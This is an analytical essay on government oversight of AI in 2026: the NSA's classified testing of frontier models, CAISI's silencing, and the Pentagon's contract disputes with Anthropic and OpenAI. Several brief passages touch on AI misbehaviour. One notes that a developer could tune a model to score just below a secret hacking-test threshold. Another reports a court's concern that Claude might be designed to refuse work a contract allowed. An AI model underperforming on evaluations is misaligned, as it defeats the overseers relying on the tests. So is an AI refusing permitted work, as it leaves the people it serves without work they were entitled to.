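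Their defenders could reply that deleting evidence in live investigations would harm crime victims because of an agency's bookkeeping. This objection is serious, but there was a solution less generous to Europol. The agency could have deleted the old datasets, and any police force that still held one lawfully could have sent it again under the new rules. This would have taken time and lost some analysis, but it would have made each force decide again whether Europol needed the data, and it would have left the supervisor's order intact. Legislators could have made a narrow exception for irreplaceable evidence.

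The harm done by a retroactive pardon is mostly to future compliance, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agency gains 10 units from keeping data unlawfully if nobody stops it, and loses 20 if watchers catch it and enforce the rule. If they catch half of all breaches, a breach costs the agency 5 units on average, so it does better to obey. Now suppose that lawmakers legalise a share *q* of the breaches that watchers catch, and the agency then keeps its gain:

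Expected gain = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × [10*q* − 20(1 − *q*)] = 15*q* − 5

An agency can expect to gain from breaking the rule once *q* exceeds one-third. Better detection raises that threshold, but only to two-thirds. Even if watchers caught every breach, the expected gain would be 30*q* − 20, which is positive if the agency expects lawmakers to rescue it more than two times in three. Agencies do not calculate like this, and Europol may not have expected a rescue in 2019, but its managers and those of other agencies have now seen one.

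Timing and process also help distinguish a correction from a reward. An agency deserves more sympathy if it reports that a rule is unworkable and asks for a change before breaking it than if it asks after being ordered to stop. It also matters whether lawmakers heard from the supervisor and gave it stronger means to enforce the new limit. By these tests, the rules for new data were largely a correction and the clauses on old data were largely a reward, although the conditions attached to those clauses made the reward smaller than a blanket pardon.

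Legalisation also distorts the agency's record. Storage that counted as a breach in May 2022 could be lawful in July, so Europol's count of violations could fall without any change in what it did. A comparison of its conduct before and after the reform would have to apply the same standard to both periods, such as how long it kept data on people it had not linked to any crime.

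## The NSA's role in testing frontier AI models since June 2026

The NSA received its role in testing AI from the president alone, unlike Europol, which received its wider powers from elected legislators. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the agency's director decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The government has kept most of the details secret, so the public has learned about the arrangement mainly from leaks, a lawsuit and an official's remarks at a conference in Maryland.

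### What the order provides

The third section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure what frontier models can do in cyber operations. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others before making "such a determination", but need not follow their advice. The wording leaves it unclear whether the director only decides which models pass the threshold or also sets it.

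The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, developers would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure important systems.

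The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer planning to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March could give the government access from 30 January. The order does not limit how long everyone else must then wait. It subjects government access to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and to rules on use, but leaves the content of those rules to the framework.

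Under a final clause, the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order cites no statute allowing it and Congress has not passed a new one.

Three days later Trump signed a related memorandum on the use of AI for national security. It directs the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within a week, the president had made the NSA an examiner of frontier models and told it to start using them quickly.

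### What the order leaves out

The order does not require the government to publish anything about its tests, not even how many models it has examined. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also provides no appeal. Like most executive orders, it ends with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable in court. If the government kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue for breach of the order, although it might argue that officials had broken some other law.

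The order also does not assign any outsider to check the results. It mentions no inspector general, congressional committee or second laboratory. Nor does it specify what happens if the NSA finds on the last day that a model is dangerous, so the developer could release the model anyway as the order is written.

The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps. The order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability, provides no new money and does not settle who will do the technical work. Developers of dangerous models may decline to take part. Those that take part will place sensitive details of their models in federal systems, which could attract hackers and foreign spies. Executive orders often leave such matters to later documents, so these omissions would matter less if the framework had publicly addressed them.

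### The shutdown of two models

The government's first forceful action against a frontier model came before the framework existed and relied on a separate legal power, export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power. The government had never used export controls this way before. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

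On 26 June the government approved a limited release of Mythos 5 to partners it did not name, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI meanwhile restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The administration issued no public order in that case. Saif Khan, a technology adviser to the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico, reported by PYMNTS. He blamed the government for dismissing the risks earlier and so failing to hire the experts it needed.

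Critics on both the left and the right said that the new system was voluntary only in name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, presented these events as proof that its author had been right to warn that the order was creating a de facto involuntary licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the progressive Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion.

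The NSA's label alone does not amount to licensing, since the order sets no penalty for refusing a test. But a developer thinking of refusing has to consider that another department has already forced a competitor to withdraw its best products within hours. One source told Axios that companies were cooperating to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

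The shutdown is weak evidence about how the NSA will behave, because the Commerce Department ordered it. But it shows how much harm a mistaken finding could do if officials acted on the NSA's label as quickly and with as little explanation.

### CAISI stops publishing

Before the June order, CAISI was the government's main contact for pre-release model testing. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The order does not mention CAISI, and it lists NIST's director only among the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

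CAISI was told to stop publishing its assessments, reportedly as a pause while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

CAISI was still not publishing its research when ABC News reported on it in November, although the government had declared the framework complete in early August. A short pause would have been easy to defend, since a new classified process might overlap with what CAISI was publishing. The agreements with developers had never guaranteed publication, and the Congressional Research Service notes that those with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. No law required CAISI to be open, so officials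 could end the practice with an instruction.

Some related work is still public. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the renamed centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other people can use the test to measure models, but its publication does not reveal how any particular model performed when the government examined it.

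### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. One official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

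People briefed on White House meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios, and Protect Democracy summarised their accounts in its court filing. The framework reportedly covers closed models, which only the developer can copy or modify, if they have advanced capabilities that could endanger national security. It apparently does not define either condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and even the developer's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review together.

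If these accounts are right, the framework has some useful protections. A log of every use could show whether an analyst had used a model for spying when the rules allowed only testing. Involving several agencies makes it harder for one of them to falsify a result. But the log only helps if someone independent reads it, and agencies that share a review can each blame the others.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. This is strange on safety grounds. Testing before release is more valuable for open models because their developers can't recall copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. The exclusion does limit the burden on small developers and academics, and the government has little power over Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models. The rules could change, so developers of open models still have reason to want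 to know them, but the White House largely left these developers out of its preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

### "All the models"

In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry audience in Bethesda, Maryland, that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access. DiMolfetta, who reported the remark, pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the developer's service, running a copy on government computers or testing a model's effect on the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model, and his remarks did not show that the voluntary programme was fully working.

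The NSA can get some of what Kosiba wants the way anyone else would, by buying released models, many of which are for sale to it, and downloading open ones. But the order offers early access only to models that pass the hacking threshold, and he wants more than that. If the NSA wants every model, it has a reason to prefer a low threshold, and its own director applies the threshold.

The agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally. Officials told the New York Times that it was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An early look at a better model could therefore help the NSA both protect American systems and break into foreign ones.

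Kosiba also promised that humans would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. That is sensible, but it depends on the checkers understanding the system. In 2009, the NSA admitted that nobody there had fully understood the software it used to search phone records.

### The lawsuit and the position in December 2026

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. On 1 September it sued and asked the court to order a quick response.

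Protect Democracy mainly argued that the public urgently needed the information, because investors, businesses and state legislators were already making decisions without knowing the federal rules, and a late release could not help them. It also pointed out that the executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework for access and partners. *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), on the group's website, added that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before and should not have the public's "blind trust".

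The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government nevertheless refused to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and supplied only an index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what the index contains:

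- a seven-page framework dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared to receive a covered model before release.

The messages in the index began five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the written rules. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed at least some of the partners and officials approved them. The only record on legal authority was a draft of the order, though other offices, such as the Justice Department, may hold a fuller legal analysis.

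The government has good reason to withhold some of this. Developers don't want competitors to see their customer lists, and thieves would like to know which hospitals or banks have a powerful hacking model on their computers. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming any.

The case for withholding the framework looks weaker. The government invoked an exemption for classified information, although the official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or the remark may have been careless. The government also cited its right to keep internal deliberations confidential and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds. Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would reveal little about the tests, because the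 NSA is not a defendant and the benchmark is classified.

In December 2026, the NSA still had its role under the order, and there was no published account of how it had used that role. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. Its last one, Chris Fall, had resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Outsiders did not know whether the framework prevents a developer from sharing a model with a foreign government (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). That matters to countries such as Britain that test models themselves.

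Congress has several proposals to choose from. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make NSA review mandatory and penalise companies that refused, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would replace behind-the-scenes pressure with a legal duty, but it would also strengthen the NSA's role before outsiders could judge how well the agency had performed. It will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would rely more on independent audits and transparency. De Mooy describes another bill that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents.

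### The case for the NSA

The NSA's staff break into well-defended foreign networks as part of their work. This experience helps them judge whether a model that does well on practice exercises would also succeed against a real network, where defenders notice intruders and respond. The agency also defends national-security systems, so it has reason to want early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. It already has the secure buildings, cleared staff and procedures for handling dangerous information that a new agency would take years to build.

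There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, or adjust it until it scored just below the threshold. An honest developer might accidentally include published tasks in its training data, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen the answers. The most realistic tasks may involve unpatched security flaws, and publishing those tasks would help attackers exploit the flaws. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the tasks which kinds of attack the NSA considers difficult.

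These reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the rules around them. A school can keep an exam paper secret while publishing the syllabus, the pass mark and the complaints procedure. De Mooy proposes something similar for AI. The detailed assessment would use classified tests, but developers would know whether to expect a review from a public screen based on computing power or general capability. The screen would need regular updates because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power.

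### Secrecy, spying and mistaken labels

The most serious worry about the NSA's role is that the agency will hoard the previously unknown software flaws that a covered model finds during the 30 days. The order set up a clearinghouse, launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, to help companies find and repair such flaws. But the order doesn't require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws it discovers while testing a model. The agency might send most of them and keep the few that are most useful for spying, which are also likely to be the most dangerous if others obtained them.

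The choice of trusted partners creates a similar conflict. Every company that gets early access to a good model can fix its own products sooner, and some of those fixes will close security holes that the NSA uses. The messages in the lawsuit suggest that the national cyber director's office runs the selection, which is better than letting the NSA choose. It is unclear how much the NSA influences the choice.

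A secret process also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. In a hypothetical example, the NSA tests 100 models, 20 of which are above the threshold, and misjudges 10% of each group. It correctly labels 18 models as covered and wrongly labels 8 others as covered, so about 31% of the models it labels as covered are mislabeled, even though the agency is honest and fairly accurate.

A second team, equally accurate and making independent mistakes, could retest every labelled model. If the government removed the label whenever the two results differed, an average of 16.2 correct labels and 0.8 wrong ones would remain, so only about 5% would be wrong. But this right of appeal would also raise the number of dangerous models the government misses from 2 to 3.8 out of 20, so a cautious government might prefer a third test to removing the label after one disagreement. An appeal or a third test is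 possible only if someone outside the first team can see the test, which the order does not provide for.

The secrecy affects people other than developers. A writer at the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that a hidden evaluation cannot help anyone find the cause when something goes wrong. The Federation of American Scientists objects more generally to accepting the results on "institutional faith". The NSA's results may be right, but outsiders cannot check them, and those who trust them are relying mostly on the agency's reputation for skill.

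### The NSA and CAISI compared

Moving the tests to CAISI would remove some of these problems and leave others in place.

| Criterion | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in cyber operations | Among the strongest in government | Narrower, with $10 million a year for all its work |
| Handling secret tests | Routine | Would probably need help from a security agency |
| Gain from keeping security flaws secret | High, because it spies on foreign networks | Little, because it has no spying mission |
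| Public results | None required, and the benchmark is classified | Published reports until the administration stopped them |
| Past conduct | Serious abuses, closely studied | No comparable scandal, but a short history |
| Stability and independence | Large and permanent, under the president's control | No permanent leader, and staff report informally to the White House |

CAISI's clearest advantage is that its staff would gain little from hiding a flaw. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and might prefer results that do not embarrass American companies. An intelligence agency probably faces less of that pressure.

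The choice depends partly on which weaknesses a government could fix. More money and better-paid engineers could improve CAISI's skills within a few years, but the NSA would still benefit from vulnerable foreign networks, whatever its budget. CAISI's loss of independence may be harder to reverse, because the officials who silenced it could do so again. If those officials control what CAISI and the NSA may publish, moving the tests to CAISI would not make the results public, but it would keep the model away from an agency with a motive to exploit what it finds.

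The NSA has few of these advantages in testing for other dangers, such as whether a model deceives its users. Experience hacking networks gives its staff no special insight into deception, and fewer of the tests need to be secret. Neither the order nor the agency's skills justify extending its role to AI safety in general.

### Which past failures matter here

The NSA's watch lists and warrantless interception are much better evidence of how it might use a model than of how it would grade one. The order, however, may give it a separate reason to grade badly. Labelling a model as covered opens the way to 30 days of access, so an agency that wants every model gains by labelling too many. Outsiders would struggle to detect this even if they knew the number of labels. If the NSA labelled nearly every new frontier model as covered, the threshold might be too low, or the models might have become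 good enough at hacking to qualify.

The NSA's false reports to the FISA Court about its phone-records searches are relevant to both testing and access. The agency broke its rules partly because staff handled restricted records as they handled other intelligence. Analysts who already use Mythos on foreign networks could make the same mistake with an unreleased model, treating it as the next version of a familiar tool when the framework allows them only to test it. If the agency then told overseers that it had followed the rules, its staff might sincerely believe it.

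The closest precedent for the danger of early access is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA built around a software flaw it had kept secret. Others later used the tool. Keeping the flaw secret was arguably part of the agency's job rather than misconduct, so a list of the NSA's violations would omit the most relevant case. The NSA could do great damage by keeping secret the flaws that a frontier model finds, even if it obeyed every law.

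The phone-records programme relied on secret legal reasoning, and under the unpublished framework officials can similarly decide in private what "covered" or "appropriate" means. Justice Department lawyers and several judges accepted the earlier reasoning, so the NSA was not solely responsible for that failure. Any agency working under the same secrecy, including CAISI, could repeat it.

Much of the NSA's older history deserves little weight here, because the people who copied telegrams in the 1960s are gone and testing a model's hacking ability does not require reading Americans' messages. But the improvements since then also deserve less credit, because many of them came from courts and auditors who supervised surveillance. The FISA Court has no obvious role in testing models unless the NSA uses one on communications that the court oversees. That leaves mainly the agency's inspector general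 and the congressional intelligence committees. To oversee the testing, they would need the test logs and staff who can tell whether a benchmark is sound.

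## The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that sell AI to the armed forces also have to decide how far to trust them, because the contracts set what the armed forces may do with the models. In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the same demand from the US Defense Department. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. OpenAI accepted the demand and negotiated limits that rest mostly on existing law.

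The department has a record of domestic spying separate from the NSA's. During the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence programme infiltrated civil-rights, anti-war and women's groups. It used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The programme is too old to show much about today's officers, but it helps explain why a supplier might want more than an assurance that the military does not spy on Americans.

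### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version built for national-security work with looser rules than the public version. By January 2026 the uses those rules allowed included offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The rules forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon decides to strike without direct human oversight.

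The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment, it asked the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

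Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on weapons that operate without human control. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that a better model would make worse.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

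Anthropic refused, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the label and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One, a 2010 law, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the Pentagon's four-page reasoning under that law. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

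Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no evidence for this. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot alter the model, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government eventually dropped the claim about live interference and argued instead that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

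On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, given the company no chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its authority under the 2010 law. Under the definition of misconduct used for other agencies, this finding is serious because it means officials used a security power to silence a critic.

The second case concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security and went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. It did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) At a hearing in May, two of the three judges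 questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). He also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

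The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against speech, whereas the majority in Washington thought it was responding to a contract term it could not accept. The courts also required different amounts of evidence, with Lin wanting some specific reason to expect sabotage and Katsas accepting a plausible fear of it. The blocked tasks are weak support for that fear if they resemble the one Lin examined. In that case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

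On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse expected the full court to agree to it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

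Meanwhile the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October. MeriTalk explained after the first rulings in the spring that contractors could still use Claude for other customers and that civilian agencies could still buy it.

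### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The company said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) show how OpenAI tried to protect these red lines.

The opening clause lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. The clauses that follow list limits:

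- **Weapons.** The models may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.
- **Other high-stakes decisions.** The models may not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules.
- **Intelligence.** Any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes, an executive order on intelligence and Pentagon directives. The clause rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".
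- **Policing.** The models may not support domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit.

Each limit is defined by a rule the government already has to follow. OpenAI can therefore complain of a breach of contract if the Pentagon breaks the law, but the limits add little if the law is weak. The weapons clause, for example, forbids nothing where Pentagon policy does not require human control, and the Pentagon writes that policy.

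OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. The published excerpts support this only in part. They give a date for one policy, the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing. The limit on directing weapons has no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle whether later changes could loosen it. The question became pressing in June, when Trump ordered a revision of that directive.

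The deal angered many users and some of OpenAI's own staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company announced stronger wording. Under the new text, the Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's system to spy on Americans within the United States, or to track or monitor them with personal data that the government has bought. The two sides had not yet formally signed the new language when Axios reported it.

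### Data the government can buy

The sentence about purchases addresses a gap in American privacy law. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to force a phone company to hand over a week of a customer's location records. In June 2026 it extended that protection to shorter periods, since even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Government agencies hold that these rulings apply only when they compel a company to produce records, and that they may therefore buy similar data from brokers without a warrant.

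The Pentagon has acknowledged buying such data but has not disclosed how much. Just Security collects press reports of some purchases. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases included people's browsing history.

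Language models make both purchased records and intercepted messages more revealing. A model can sometimes identify an anonymous author from writing style or infer political views the author never stated, though some of its answers will be wrong.

A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies calls for extra care with sensitive purchased data, but lets each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' information. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills are pending.

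OpenAI's original contract protected only "private information", which would have left purchased location and browsing records available for analysis. The amendment is thus the clearest case of the published terms forbidding something the government considers lawful. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the amendment a "significant improvement" on surveillance, though not on weapons.

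The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument. Suppose an analyst uses an AI model to search a million purchased phone records for one foreign agent. The Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only the agent, even though the model had processed the movements of every American in the file. The government already uses similar reasoning when it says its foreign-intelligence programmes are not domestic surveillance, although they collect Americans' messages.

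### The NSA and other intelligence agencies

When it announced the amendment, OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. Supplying them would require a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national-security partnerships, said the exclusion also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps.

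The exclusion was never permanent, since the two sides could lift it by signing another document. Mulligan described it as part of the agreement, but OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the department "affirmed" it, and the contract language OpenAI quoted there does not include it.

The public evidence for the exclusion dates from March 2026, and the exclusion may no longer hold. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put their models on its classified networks. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models. Neither event proves that OpenAI now serves the NSA, but a new agreement for classified work could take effect without public notice.

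There is better evidence that the NSA has used Anthropic's models. Lin's order cites news reports from around mid-April that the agency had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's powerful hacking model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was adopting an Anthropic product weeks after the department's head had declared the company a security risk. Officials later described NSA tests of Mythos on the networks of the American military and of foreign rivals.

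These accounts concern hacking and network defence, which Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed. They neither show that the NSA has run Claude or Mythos on Americans' messages or purchased records nor rule it out, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced President Biden's rules on AI for national security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the memorandum as forbidding the use of AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens. Unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, so the ban adds little to the limits on what agencies may do. It could still help an analyst who wants to refuse an improper order, since a presidential instruction is easier to cite than a disputed reading of a statute.

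Just Security criticised the memorandum for giving no details of how agencies should protect civil liberties. The administration had planned to issue a framework of safeguards in September.

The memorandum is more specific about suppliers, requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their technology. No company may be able to disable, weaken or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* connects these rules to the dispute with Anthropic. In it, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the rules settle who controls a working system but not who decides which uses are lawful. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits,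 but doubts that people will trust this administration to apply it.

The rule against changing systems may conflict with OpenAI's contract. The company says it fully controls its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around its models, and can update it to check that the Pentagon respects the company's red lines. If blocking a new kind of surveillance counts as a material change, OpenAI would need the Pentagon's approval to do it.

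### Should a supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses AI. This argument is most persuasive for urgent decisions. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits. Officers under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone. If each of eight suppliers also set its own rules, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

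This is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it does not justify trying to cut the company off from civilian agencies and from contractors' private business. When Lin first blocked the measures in March, she said that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

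The argument also depends on elected leaders having set the limits, and they have not done so for purchased data. One chamber of Congress voted for a ban, and the other did not vote. In practice, "lawful" then means that government lawyers have found no rule against something. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into defence and intelligence legislation, which would answer the objection to unelected executives setting them better than leaving the decision to the Pentagon.

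Critics of the "all lawful uses" clause add that officials can secretly stretch the law, as they did when they persuaded judges that nearly all Americans' phone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. That danger is real, but it also applies to contract terms. "Mass", "domestic" and "surveillance" can be stretched as easily as "relevant", and the Pentagon already maintains that buying data in bulk is not mass domestic surveillance. A supplier that relied on those words alone might never learn that its customer read them differently. Naming purchased data in the contract is safer, and Anthropic had reportedly sought that guarantee too.

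### Terms on uses the supplier cannot see

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. Its executives had to trust the Pentagon to comply or hope that someone would tell them about a breach.

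OpenAI says that its arrangement lets it verify compliance independently. The models run only in the cloud, filters examine how people use them, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. These measures help verify compliance with some contract terms more than others.

| Term | Could OpenAI notice a breach? |
|---|---|
| Cloud use only | Probably, because the Pentagon would need a copy of the model to run it elsewhere |
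| No use by intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Often, because OpenAI should know which offices have accounts, though another office could pass results to the NSA |
| No independent direction of weapons where policy requires human control | Sometimes, but a remote model could still choose targets for a connected weapon |
| No deliberate domestic surveillance | Seldom, because the same request may be lawful or forbidden depending on whose data it concerns |

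A request to summarise a phone's movements looks the same whether the phone belongs to a foreign officer or an American protester. Filters also struggle to find rare events. If Pentagon staff sent ten million requests in a month and 1,000 of them broke the surveillance clause, a filter that caught 80% of the breaches and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other requests would produce 800 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Engineers with clearances would have to investigate all of them, often without knowing where the data came from. If they found a breach, secrecy rules would limit what they could tell colleagues without clearances, let alone the public.

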